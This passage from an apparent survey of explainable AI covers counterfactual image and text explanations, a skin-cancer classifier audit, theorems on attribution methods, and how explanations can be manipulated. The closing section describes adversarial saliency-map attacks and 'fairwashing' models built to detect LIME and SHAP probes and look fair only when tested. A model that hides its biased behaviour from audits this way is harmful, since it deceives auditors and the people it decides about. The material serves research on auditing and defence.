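Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, did without a generator and borrowed the changes from a second photograph. To explain why a network called a bird a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant, they took a photograph that the network did call a cormorant (the *distractor*) and looked for the fewest regions to copy across. They copied cells of the last convolutional layer's feature maps F, not pixels:

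new features = (1 − a) × F(original) + a × P × F(distractor)

Here a is 1 for each replaced cell and 0 elsewhere, and P specifies which distractor cell goes where. The aim is to change the predicted class by replacing as few cells as possible. There are too many combinations to check them all, so the program tries every pair of cells, keeps the swap that most raises the log-probability of the other class, and repeats until the predicted class changes. On a 7 × 7 grid, the first step tests 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps.

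For a network that recognises 200 bird species, this took 7.4 swaps on average when the second species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it resembled the first. The chosen regions lay on the bird 97% of the time. Different distractor photographs of the same species led to the same first cell in 78% of cases, so the choice of distractor affects the explanation somewhat.

The method can only swap in regions that appear in the distractor image. In one example, it replaced a bird's head with the other bird's long legs. The swapped regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) therefore required matching parts and used several distractors, which made the swaps 27% more consistent. Another problem is that the user sees a picture with one region pasted over another, but the network classified altered feature maps and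 never processed that picture.

Goyal and colleagues also used the swaps to teach 26 graduate students to tell bird species apart. The students classified 78.8% of new birds correctly, compared with 74.3% after feedback from Grad-CAM and 71.1% after being told only that they were wrong. The difference between the swaps and Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance.

### Moving through a generator's latent space

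A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of a generator that turns a list of numbers into an image and a discriminator that classifies images as generated or real. Developers train the two against each other until the generated images look real. The possible lists form the *latent space*, and changing a list slightly usually gives another realistic image, perhaps with larger eyes or a different background.

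StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), looks for single numbers in the latent space that affect the classifier. It trains a generator together with an encoder, which turns a real photograph into a list of numbers, and minimises

realism loss + smoothness loss + reconstruction error + classifier difference

The last term compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the reconstruction, so the generator has to preserve the details the classifier uses. The program then shifts each number up and down for many images and measures how much the target class's score rises on average. It keeps the number with the largest effect, sets aside the images for which that change is enough, and repeats the search on the rest. People have to look at the pictures to work out what each number controls. For a classifier of perceived age, everyone in a small study used the word "glasses"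 to describe what the number with the largest effect controlled.

The main measure of success was the share of 1,000 images whose label changed when the program adjusted up to ten of these numbers:

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |

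The retinal result shows that a generator can badly distort an explanation. Without the classifier term, the generator produced only retinas that the classifier labeled healthy, because it had not learned to draw the subtle signs of disease. No search through its latent space could therefore have found the signs the classifier relied on. For cats and dogs, which differ in many ways, ten changes rarely reversed the label, but forty reversed it for 94% of images.

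An earlier GAN method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, by Sumedha Singla and colleagues, takes an image and a desired score and produces a version of the image with roughly that score. Raising the desired score in steps produces a series in which the relevant features grow stronger. *DISSECT* (2021) points out that the method finds only one route to the other class, whereas StylEx can separate several. Progressive Exaggeration also has a subtler bias, because its discriminator compares each generated image with real images that received the desired score. Suppose a skin classifier uses only colour, but photographs of malignant lesions more often contain a ruler. The generator may then add a ruler to make its "malignant" image look typical, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to rulers.

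### Guiding a diffusion model

GANs are often unstable to train, and according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), *diffusion models* have become the standard instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training images x become noisy images

z = √α × x + √(1 − α) × noise

where α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over many steps, and the network learns to undo one step at a time. Starting from pure noise, it produces a new image.

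Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, start from the photograph they want to explain. Their method, DiME, adds noise up to step 60 of 200 and then removes it again. At each step it also moves the image in the direction that reduces

λ₁ × classification loss + λ₂ × perceptual distance from the original

The two terms play the same roles as in Wachter and colleagues' objective. The classifier was trained only on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore fully denoises the image at every step, computes the gradient on the clean result, and applies it to the noisy image. One attempt takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model. If the label has not changed by the end, DiME raises λ₁ and tries again.

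Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME on face classifiers. For smiles, it scored 3.17 on a measure of how far a set of generated images is from real ones (lower is better), compared with 29.4 for the best earlier method. A face-recognition network matched 98.3% of the altered faces to the original person. Jeanneret and colleagues also counted how many attributes changed besides the smile, but warned that this count can mislead because it assumes, often falsely, that attributes are unrelated in the data. None of these measures shows whether the classifier normally relies on the features that were changed.

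A diffusion model does not completely prevent adversarial changes either. *DocVCE* (2025), which presents a method for scanned documents, found that guidance by the classifier's plain gradient generally produced adversarial examples. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) filters the gradient. Its diffusion model can generate images of a requested class, so it has implicitly learned what distinguishes the classes. The method discards the parts of the classifier's gradient that point in a clearly different direction from the diffusion model's own. This removes noise, but it could also remove a shortcut. If a classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon and the diffusion model does not associate the two, the filter may delete the spoon from the explanation, even though the spoon is what a developer would most want to know about.

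Another weakness is that these methods tend to alter many parts of an image at once. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, allow changes only inside a region chosen beforehand, which a user can draw by hand. If the label changes, the edits inside that region were enough to change it.

### An audit of skin-cancer classifiers

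The most thorough use of generated counterfactuals so far is an audit in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a May 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. They examined five programs that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were phone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. All five programs performed unsatisfactorily on 282 photographs that none of them could have seen in training.

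DeGrave and colleagues used an improved version of Progressive Exaggeration. Their discriminator compares generated images with all real images, not just those with the desired score, so training no longer rewards the generator for adding irrelevant features. They trained ten generators, one for each program on each of two image collections. One collection contained ordinary photographs and the other *dermoscopic* images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. From each original, a generator produced one version that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other guards against mistaking a flaw found in all the generator's images for a feature the program uses.

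Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible artefacts. This left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, or 960 pairs across the five programs. The dermatologists then studied the pairs separately, in random order, without knowing which program a pair came from or which version was "malignant". For each pair, they judged which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences, at first in their own words and later with the help of a list compiled from those answers. These were some of the features they found:

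| Feature | Effect on the programs |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | more malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | usually more malignant |
| Irregular pigment network | more malignant for DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images |
| Darker surrounding skin | more malignant, on ordinary photographs |
| Pinker surrounding skin | depends on the program |
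| Hair | usually more benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant on ordinary photographs |
| Prominent skin grooves | more benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |

Dermatologists also use the first three features. DeGrave and colleagues found no medical literature that establishes the others as common signs, though some may carry indirect information, such as where on the body a lesion is. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

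They checked one finding, the effect of pinkness, by experiment. The pinkness usually covered the whole image, as a change of lighting or camera settings would, so they shifted the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula instead of a generator. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest effect of any colour shift was to lower DeepDerm's output by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is strong evidence that pinkness affects the scores, but no reliable formula exists for adding an irregular pigment network or removing skin grooves, so the evidence for most other features comes from the generated pairs.

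The generators influenced the results in other ways too. DeGrave and colleagues wanted differences that people could see, so they reduced the penalty for departing from the original image from 100 to 3. How often a feature appeared in the pairs depends on how easily a generator can change it as well as on the program's sensitivity to it. The same features did change when a generator was retrained. But the generators could not separate darker skin from darker lighting, so the audit does not show whether the programs respond to skin tone. A response to either would be worrying, particularly for SIIM-ISIC, which had the strongest response and was trained only on images of light skin.

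### What a heat map shows on the same images

A saliency map of a skin lesion shows where the program found its evidence. If the map highlights the lesion, the program could be responding to its darkness, number of colours or pigment network, since all three are in the same place. If the program responds to the colour balance, a faithful map may spread over the whole picture and look like noise. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about medical images where the important information is texture. A generated pair of images shows what changed without marking where, so a reader may miss a small difference that had a large effect on the score.

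Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations can be used together. *RoentMod* describes a generator that adds a disease to a healthy chest X-ray. Its developers measured how this changed classifiers' predictions for other diseases, then used saliency maps to check whether the classifiers were responding to the added disease.

Subtracting a counterfactual from the original also gives a kind of map. In *COIN*, Shvetsov, Ariva and colleagues (2024) trained a GAN to turn CT scans classified as abnormal into normal ones. Their generator produces only the change to add to the scan, so that healthy tissue stays as it was. The training also penalises large and scattered changes. The difference between the two scans serves as an outline of the tumour, and training requires no hand-drawn outlines. On kidney scans from a hospital in Tartu, these outlines matched radiologists' annotations far better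 than maps from RISE and two relatives of Grad-CAM. Shvetsov and colleagues blame the weaker match on the coarse grid and on the tendency of Grad-CAM and its relatives to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

This makes COIN a better tool for finding tumours, but not necessarily a more faithful explanation. If the classifier recognises a tumour by its edge, a faithful map would mark only the edge. But the generator would probably remove the whole tumour, because a scan with part of a tumour does not look normal.

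Realistic counterfactual images can also be mistaken for forecasts of a patient's disease. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that ophthalmologists could hardly tell diffusion counterfactuals of retinas from real scans, and suggests showing patients with diabetes how their eyes might look with good or poor control of their blood sugar. But the generator learned which image changes alter a classifier's output, not how the disease progresses in one person's eye.

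### Small edits to a text

Replacing a word is always visible, so text has no equivalent of the invisible noise in images. Most replacements produce nonsense, but a language model can supply fluent ones. Suppose a classifier rates the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive. Changing one of its nine words, "superb", to "wooden" may make the rating negative.

MiCE, which Alexis Ross, Ana Marasović and Matthew Peters introduced in 2021, searches for such edits. It first trains a language model to fill gaps in texts of a given class. To explain a decision, it uses the classifier's gradient to find the most influential words, blanks them out and has the language model fill the gaps with text that fits the other class. It repeats this with more or fewer gaps to find the smallest edit that changes the decision. Researchers usually measure the share of texts whose label changes,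 the share of words edited and the fluency of the result.

Polyjuice, from the same year, generates variations of a sentence without using the classifier. The user can request a particular kind of change, such as a negation or a deletion, and then test which variations change the classifier's decision. This works with any classifier, but it finds only changes that a fluent writer might make. It would probably miss the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" in message headers, because a language model is unlikely to rewrite a header. MiCE might blank out "Posting", since the gradient guides its choice, but it still depends on the language model to fill the gap with something that changes the decision.

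### Language models' counterfactuals for their own answers

A large language model can also be asked what would have changed its answer. Suppose it predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have made the risk low. The model might reply that a pressure of 110 would have. The doctor can check this by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation, where its earlier answer can't influence it.

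Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models. They used simplified datasets on incomes, house prices and heart disease, each with two to four features and 1,600 to 1,936 possible cases. They asked every model for its prediction on every case, so they knew exactly where its decision boundary lay and which counterfactual was closest. They measured distance as the average change per feature, relative to the feature's range, so that 1 is the distance from one extreme of the data to the other. The *excess distance* is how much further a valid counterfactual lies from the original than the closest one does.

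They asked for counterfactuals in two ways, once without further conditions and once with the instruction to make the smallest possible change. The results for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, are typical:

| | Any change: excess distance | Any change: closest found | Smallest change: excess distance | Smallest change: closest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 4.3% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
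| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

Without the instruction, all of o3's counterfactuals changed its answer, but they went far past the decision boundary. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in the data, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. With the instruction, only about 40% of its counterfactuals changed the answer. Across the seven models, the success rate on the income data fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. In the toy lender example, the first kind of counterfactual would tell the refused applicant to earn £200,000 and clear her debts, which would get her the loan but is too extreme to be useful. The second kind would often tell her to earn an amount such as £31,000, at which the lender would still refuse her.

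Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. When they reworded the prediction task 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so an unstable decision boundary did not explain these failures. Poor arithmetic could not explain the failures of the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four cases 98% to 100% of the time. In 30 chains of reasoning from another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, they found that the model never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case and treated the boundary as if it belonged to another system. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

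More capable models did not do consistently better. Gemma 2, an open model from 2024, had the highest rate of finding the closest counterfactual, at 31.5%. These figures may not hold for the much stronger models released since the study. Mayne and colleagues suggest that general progress might not be enough, because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. A developer can avoid the problem by using the model only to propose edits, then testing each one in a new conversation and keeping the smallest that changes the answer.

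## Whether a saliency map can answer a what-if question

A refused applicant who sees a large negative attribution for income may conclude that earning more would raise her score. Researchers read attributions this way too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival results.

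For the toy lender, attributions do answer such questions. Dividing the income attribution of −1.0 by the applicant's difference from the average income, −10, gives the weight of 0.10, and the weights determine the effect of any change. For a curved model, this can fail even with a single feature. Take an input of 2, a baseline of 0 and two models:

f(x) = x/2 and g(x) = 2x − 0.75x²

Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, x = 2. Any method that satisfies completeness, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, therefore gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But at the input, the first model's slope is 0.5 and the second's is −1. Increasing x to 2.2 raises the first score to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.77.

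The attribution of 1 correctly describes what would happen if x returned to its baseline, since both scores would fall by 1. Sarpong and Commey describe SHAP with marginal draws as answering this question. When features interact, however, the attribution can be wrong even about a return to baseline. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' three-feature example, C's attribution is only half the drop in the score when C is removed, because SHAP also counts the cases in which A or B is already missing and C contributes less.

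### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues asked how reliably a person could infer a model's behaviour from its attributions alone. They framed this as a hypothesis test. The user picks a feature, a range around its present value, and two rival hypotheses about the score within that range, such as "it rises with income" and "it falls with income". She then looks at the attribution and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis. The test's *specificity* is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. For any complete and linear attribution method, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

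specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

"Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function. The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. The class of possible models must also include models that follow either hypothesis inside the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLUs meet this condition.

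The proof changes a model outside the range. Raising or lowering the score near the baseline can give the model any attribution without affecting its behaviour near the input. So two models can have the same attribution even though the score rises with income in one and falls in the other. If the user, on seeing that attribution, has probability p of rejecting the hypothesis that the score rises, her specificity is at most 1 − p and her sensitivity at most p.

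Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a worst case may not be typical. For simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution did not match the sign of the slope in a quarter to a half of cases.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five containing tables and three containing small images. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it gave a higher average output than lowering it. They checked whether the attributions predicted this result and whether the attributions identified the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat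 guessing on the images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they do not show whether a map can identify an influential region.

### Querying the model

Someone with access to the model can try the change directly. It takes one model call to find that the toy lender would return −0.5 if the applicant earned 35. A question about a range of values takes more calls. To test whether a feature matters within a range, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest trying random values from that range and concluding that the feature matters if any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount. This test never wrongly concludes that a feature matters, but it can miss a narrow spike between the values tried, so a guarantee requires a limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

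Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in the output when a feature moves by up to 5%. By their formula, testing five random values of the feature succeeds more than 90% of the time. For ten features together, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the same reliability takes about 20,000 calls to the model, because the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features.

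For very small changes, the gradient is enough, and it correctly shows that g is falling at 2. How small the change has to be depends on the model. Following the slope of −1 from 2 down to 0 predicts a score of 3, but the actual score there is 0. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be wrong even about tiny changes, because they depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. *VARSHAP* (2025) therefore proposes a local alternative to SHAP, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness but keeps linearity. Each proposal removes something the impossibility proof relies on, but this alone does not guarantee correct answers to what-if questions.

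### What one explanation reveals about other cases

A counterfactual explanation gives a correct what-if answer for one changed input. People naturally extend it to other inputs, assuming for instance that if an income of 40 is enough, 41 must be too. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examined when such conclusions are safe. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that was possible given the original prediction alone.

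If we know only that a model is differentiable, neither a gradient nor an ordinary counterfactual is informative about its predictions for a finite random sample of other cases. For any set of predictions on that sample, some differentiable model makes them and has the same explanation. The same holds for SHAP if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

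A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the closest is informative even for these rich classes, because every nearer input must get the original decision. The refused applicant's closest counterfactual in straight-line distance is an income of 32 and a debt of 1, about 4.5 away. She can conclude that an income of 33 and a debt of 3, only 3.6 away, would still be refused. Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods lack this guarantee, although the exact solvers described earlier can provide it for some models.

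Knowing that the model is simple also helps. Suppose the lender reveals that an application with an income of 45 and a debt of 5 would score 0.5, and that scores never change by more than 0.224 per thousand pounds of straight-line distance between applications. The applicant then knows that the lender would approve every application within about 2.2 thousand pounds of that one. Günther and colleagues' negative results concern conclusions that are certain. An explanation may still be evidence that some behaviour is more likely, and they consider explanations a useful heuristic for finding bugs.

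### Advice that has to jump

One could also design an attribution to guide people towards a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, set two requirements for such an attribution. It must be *recourse sensitive*, meaning that it points towards a good enough result whenever the person can reach one. It must also be continuous, so that people with nearly identical features get nearly identical advice. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, for any measure of benefit based on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements.

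To see why, take a model with one feature, f(x) = x² − 1, that approves a person when f(x) is 0 or more. Suppose a person can change x by at most 1. The model refuses everyone between −1 and 1. Someone at 0.5 can get approved only by moving right, to 1, because moving left takes her no further than −0.5. For someone at −0.5, only moving left works. If the sign of the attribution is to show which way to move, it must be positive just to the right of 0 and negative just to the left. A continuous attribution, such as the gradient 2x, must then be 0 at x = 0. But a person at 0 can get approved by moving 1 in either direction, and an attribution of 0 indicates neither direction.

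The theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the counterfactual and the original input is an attribution. The closest counterfactual always leads to approval, so continuity fails instead. For someone at 0.01, the closest counterfactual is 0.99 to the right, while for someone at −0.01 it is 0.99 to the left. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over continuity. But they warn that even if exact ties are rare, many people may be close enough to one for a small change in their data to reverse the advice they receive.

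They illustrate the problem with a program that checks profile photographs, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch rail card. The program accepts a photograph if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. In one rejected photograph, the two averages were equal. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients assigned 0 to every pixel. LIME, which treated the person and the background as two parts, gave all pixels a large positive value, and SHAP gave them a tiny negative one. Each map was uniform, but brightening or darkening the whole photograph leaves the contrast unchanged. None of the maps shows the user a change that would have worked, such as darkening only the background.

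One possible solution is to offer several answers, such as the nearest approved point on each side. Someone at 0.01 then gets the options +0.99 and −1.01, and someone at −0.01 gets +1.01 and −0.99, which is almost the same list. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest using more abstract features. For example, "increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected photograph, whichever part is brighter.

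The conflict does not arise if the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs contains only approved inputs. Every refused input then has a single closest approved input, which changes continuously as the refused input changes. The toy lender's approved region is convex, and so is the approved region of any other model that compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

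### Rankings of correlated features

Even weighted sums can give unstable answers when developers retrain a model on correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values over many cases. They call a ranking *faithful* to a model if it puts the feature with the larger importance first, *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model, and *complete* if it ranks every pair without ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up.)

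It has been proved that no feature ranking can be stable, free of ties and consistent with every model if the class of models has the *Rashomon property*. A class has this property if, for any two features in the same correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. A stable ranking without ties must put one of the features first, so it contradicts one of the two models. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it.

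For example, suppose that income and savings, measured on the same scale, almost always rise and fall together. A model with weights of 0.08 for income and 0.02 for savings then gives nearly the same scores as one with the weights reversed. Each attribution is correct for its own model, and the models differ on what-if questions. Raising income alone by 10 adds 0.8 to the first model's score and 0.2 to the second's.

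The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, so how often it applies depends on how often correlation produces that property. Caraker and colleagues prove that correlation produces it if the features are interchangeable in the data, the class includes every model obtained by swapping them, and some model treats them unequally. They also argue, informally as they acknowledge, that ordinary training almost never produces exact ties. If one feature has a stronger effect than the other, the ranking may be stable, but their simulations gave different results for how much stronger it must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effect of 0.2, the order of the two features differed in 48% of pairs of retrained models in one simulation and in no pairs in another.

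Their remedy is to average the importance over about 25 retrained models and report ties between features that can't be separated. The result describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not the particular model that refused an applicant. The theorem does not show that an attribution for that model is wrong.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A counterfactual search can check whether changing the features that a map ranks highest would change the decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* defines two measures for this. The *necessity* of a feature's value is the share of requested counterfactuals that the search can find by changing that feature alone. Its *sufficiency* is the drop in the search's success rate when that feature must stay fixed and all the others may change.

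The toy lender refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5. Changing either feature alone can reverse the refusal, so both values are necessary for it and neither is sufficient. If her income were 20, clearing her debt would raise her score only to −1, so she would still be refused. Her income would then be both necessary and sufficient for the refusal, and her debt would be neither, even though a pound of debt still affects the score twice as much as a pound of income.

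The paper argues that counterfactuals are mainly about necessity, while LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring sufficiency. In its example, a model approves if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both features equal 1. LIME and SHAP give x₁ much more importance because of its larger weight. But lowering either x₁ by 0.12 or x₂ by 0.51 reverses the decision, so a person who can easily change x₂ should not ignore x₂.

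The researchers applied the measures to 200 cases from each of three datasets on income and credit. In the German credit data, which have 20 features, none of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest had a necessity above 50%, and many values were below 30%. Changing only the features outside the top three almost always changed the decision. Sufficiency was near zero in two datasets and below 20% in the third. Higher-ranked features tended to be more necessary, so the rankings contained some information about what would change the decision. The comparison is harsh, however, because it sets one feature against 17 others. The necessity measure also counts only distinct counterfactuals, and changing a yes-or-no feature alone can produce only one, however many the researchers request.

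The paper also derives attributions from counterfactuals, scoring each feature by how often it changes in a set of them. In the German data, the scores from DiCE correlated only weakly with those from LIME and SHAP (below 0.25), and sometimes negatively. DiCE deliberately varies which features it changes, so a feature can score highly because changing it is another way to alter the decision, even if it has little influence on the model's original score.

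*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) connects the two tools more directly. It takes the difference in score between an input and its counterfactual and divides it among the features that changed. For the toy lender, this splits the gain in the same proportions as an attribution that uses the counterfactual as its baseline. When features interact, part of the gain comes from changing them together, and an ordinary Shapley calculation splits that part equally among them. *Aumann-SHAP* instead divides the move into small steps and uses the scores along the way to set each feature's share of the joint gain.

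## How explanations can be manipulated and what they give away

The errors described so far are unintentional. But a lender that discriminates has a reason to distort its explanations, and a competitor that wants to copy the lender's model has a reason to collect them.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, which is hardly visible, and kept the predicted label the same. In one case, the predicted label was still "trailer truck", but the saliency map now highlighted a cloud above the truck. The attack worked on the plain gradient, on Integrated Gradients and on DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate. Ghorbani and colleagues had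 in mind cases such as a doctor using a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

Even random noise that moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000, but the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. Only the deliberate alterations moved the highlighted area to another part of the picture.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map freely. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

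‖map(x′) − target map‖² + γ × ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²

The attack alters an image to minimize a loss with two terms. One pulls the saliency map towards a target map, and the other keeps the network's output the same. The attack gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and another image a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". In 100 tests of each of six methods, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the predicted class never changed. The search follows gradients, so this attacker needs the network's weights as well as the image.

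### Curvature and smoothing

All the images to which a network gives the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. For a weighted sum, such as the toy lender's score, the surface is flat, so no alteration of the input can change the gradient. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient. For a smooth network and a gradient map scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

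change in the map ≤ largest curvature × distance moved along the surface

The two-patch score, max(a, b), is an extreme case. If the patches have strengths a = 0.51 and b = 0.50, the score is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map marks only the first patch. If a falls to 0.50 and b rises to 0.51, the score is still 0.51, but the map marks only the second. The score's surface has a corner where a = b, and a ReLU network has a great many such corners. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the effect tends to grow with the number of inputs, because thousands of tiny changes can all push the gradient the same way. They also point out that each map accurately describes how the network responds to its image. The fault lies in the network, which responds so differently to two nearly identical images.

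As a defence, Dombrowski and colleagues round off the corners. The network still makes its predictions with ReLUs, but for the map they replace each one with

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

which is close to a ReLU when β is large and much smoother when β is small. A value of about 1 worked well and largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. In the two-patch example, it gives each patch a gradient of about 0.50 both before and after the change. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed map directly, but with much less success. SmoothGrad offered similar protection, though it takes 10 to 50 backward passes where softplus takes one.

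The smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, small changes to b have no effect on the real score, yet the smoothed gradient is 0.69 for a and 0.31 for b. Stability also limits how well a map can serve as advice. Fokkema and colleagues note that SmoothGrad is provably stable, so by their theorem there must be models for which it fails to point people towards a better decision.

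### Models that behave well only when tested

A dishonest developer can manipulate the model instead of the input. *Off-manifold* inputs are unlike any real case, and a model's behaviour on them affects many explanations but no real decisions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that a developer can freely choose a model's gradient in the directions that lead away from real data. Suppose each loan application lists salary, other income and their total. The lender can add 0.05 × (total − salary − other income) to the score without changing any real applicant's result, because the added term is always zero for them. If salary previously had a weight of 0.05, its gradient is now zero.

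LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they test a model on artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models of this form:

- if the input looks like a real case, return the biased model's decision;
- otherwise, return the decision of a harmless model.

They trained a standard classifier to tell real cases from altered copies like those that LIME or SHAP would make. Their biased models used only race or gender. One labelled every African-American defendant in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in Florida, as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. The harmless model used a single feature unconnected with race or, for the credit data, the loan rate as a share of income. The first two columns of figures give the share of test cases in which the explanation no longer ranked the sensitive feature first.

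| Data | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Decisions that still match the biased model (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (race) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit (gender) | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's attribution to race changed from −0.42 to 0, and the harmless feature received 0.42 instead. The model built to manipulate LIME's explanations still made the same decisions about real people as the biased model. The version for SHAP misclassified some real people as artificial and applied the harmless model to them, so it lost a quarter of the biased decisions on the crime data. SHAP's explanations were also harder to manipulate when the harmless model combined two features. The attributions have to add up, so SHAP spreads them over several features when no single one accounts for the output, and the manipulation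 then worked in only 67% to 71% of cases.

Changing LIME's settings did not expose the disguise. Running both methods may help, since a model disguised against LIME did not deceive SHAP, though a model disguised against SHAP sometimes deceived LIME too. The disguise depended mainly on how well the developer's detector could recognise artificial inputs. When the detector was poor, both methods correctly ranked race first. The realistic replacements described earlier, such as conditional draws, should therefore make the deception harder as well as improve the explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to defend the two methods against this attack.

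An auditor could have detected the discrimination in these models without explanations, by comparing their decisions about real people of different races. Subtler discrimination is harder to separate from legitimate differences between applicants, and auditors would most want to rely on explanations in those cases. Popoola and Sheppard regard *fairwashing*, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair, as a risk inherent in all post-hoc methods, and conclude that such methods can never certify that a model is fair.

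### Counterfactuals that depend on where the search starts

Developers can also exploit gradient-based searches, which may miss the closest counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks so that the search finds only distant counterfactuals when it starts from a person's real data, but finds a close one when that data is first altered slightly in a particular way. An auditor who compares two groups finds that recourse is equally difficult for both. The developer can then give one group advice that is much easier to follow by altering its members' data before running the search. In one illustration, the alteration added half a year to a man's age.

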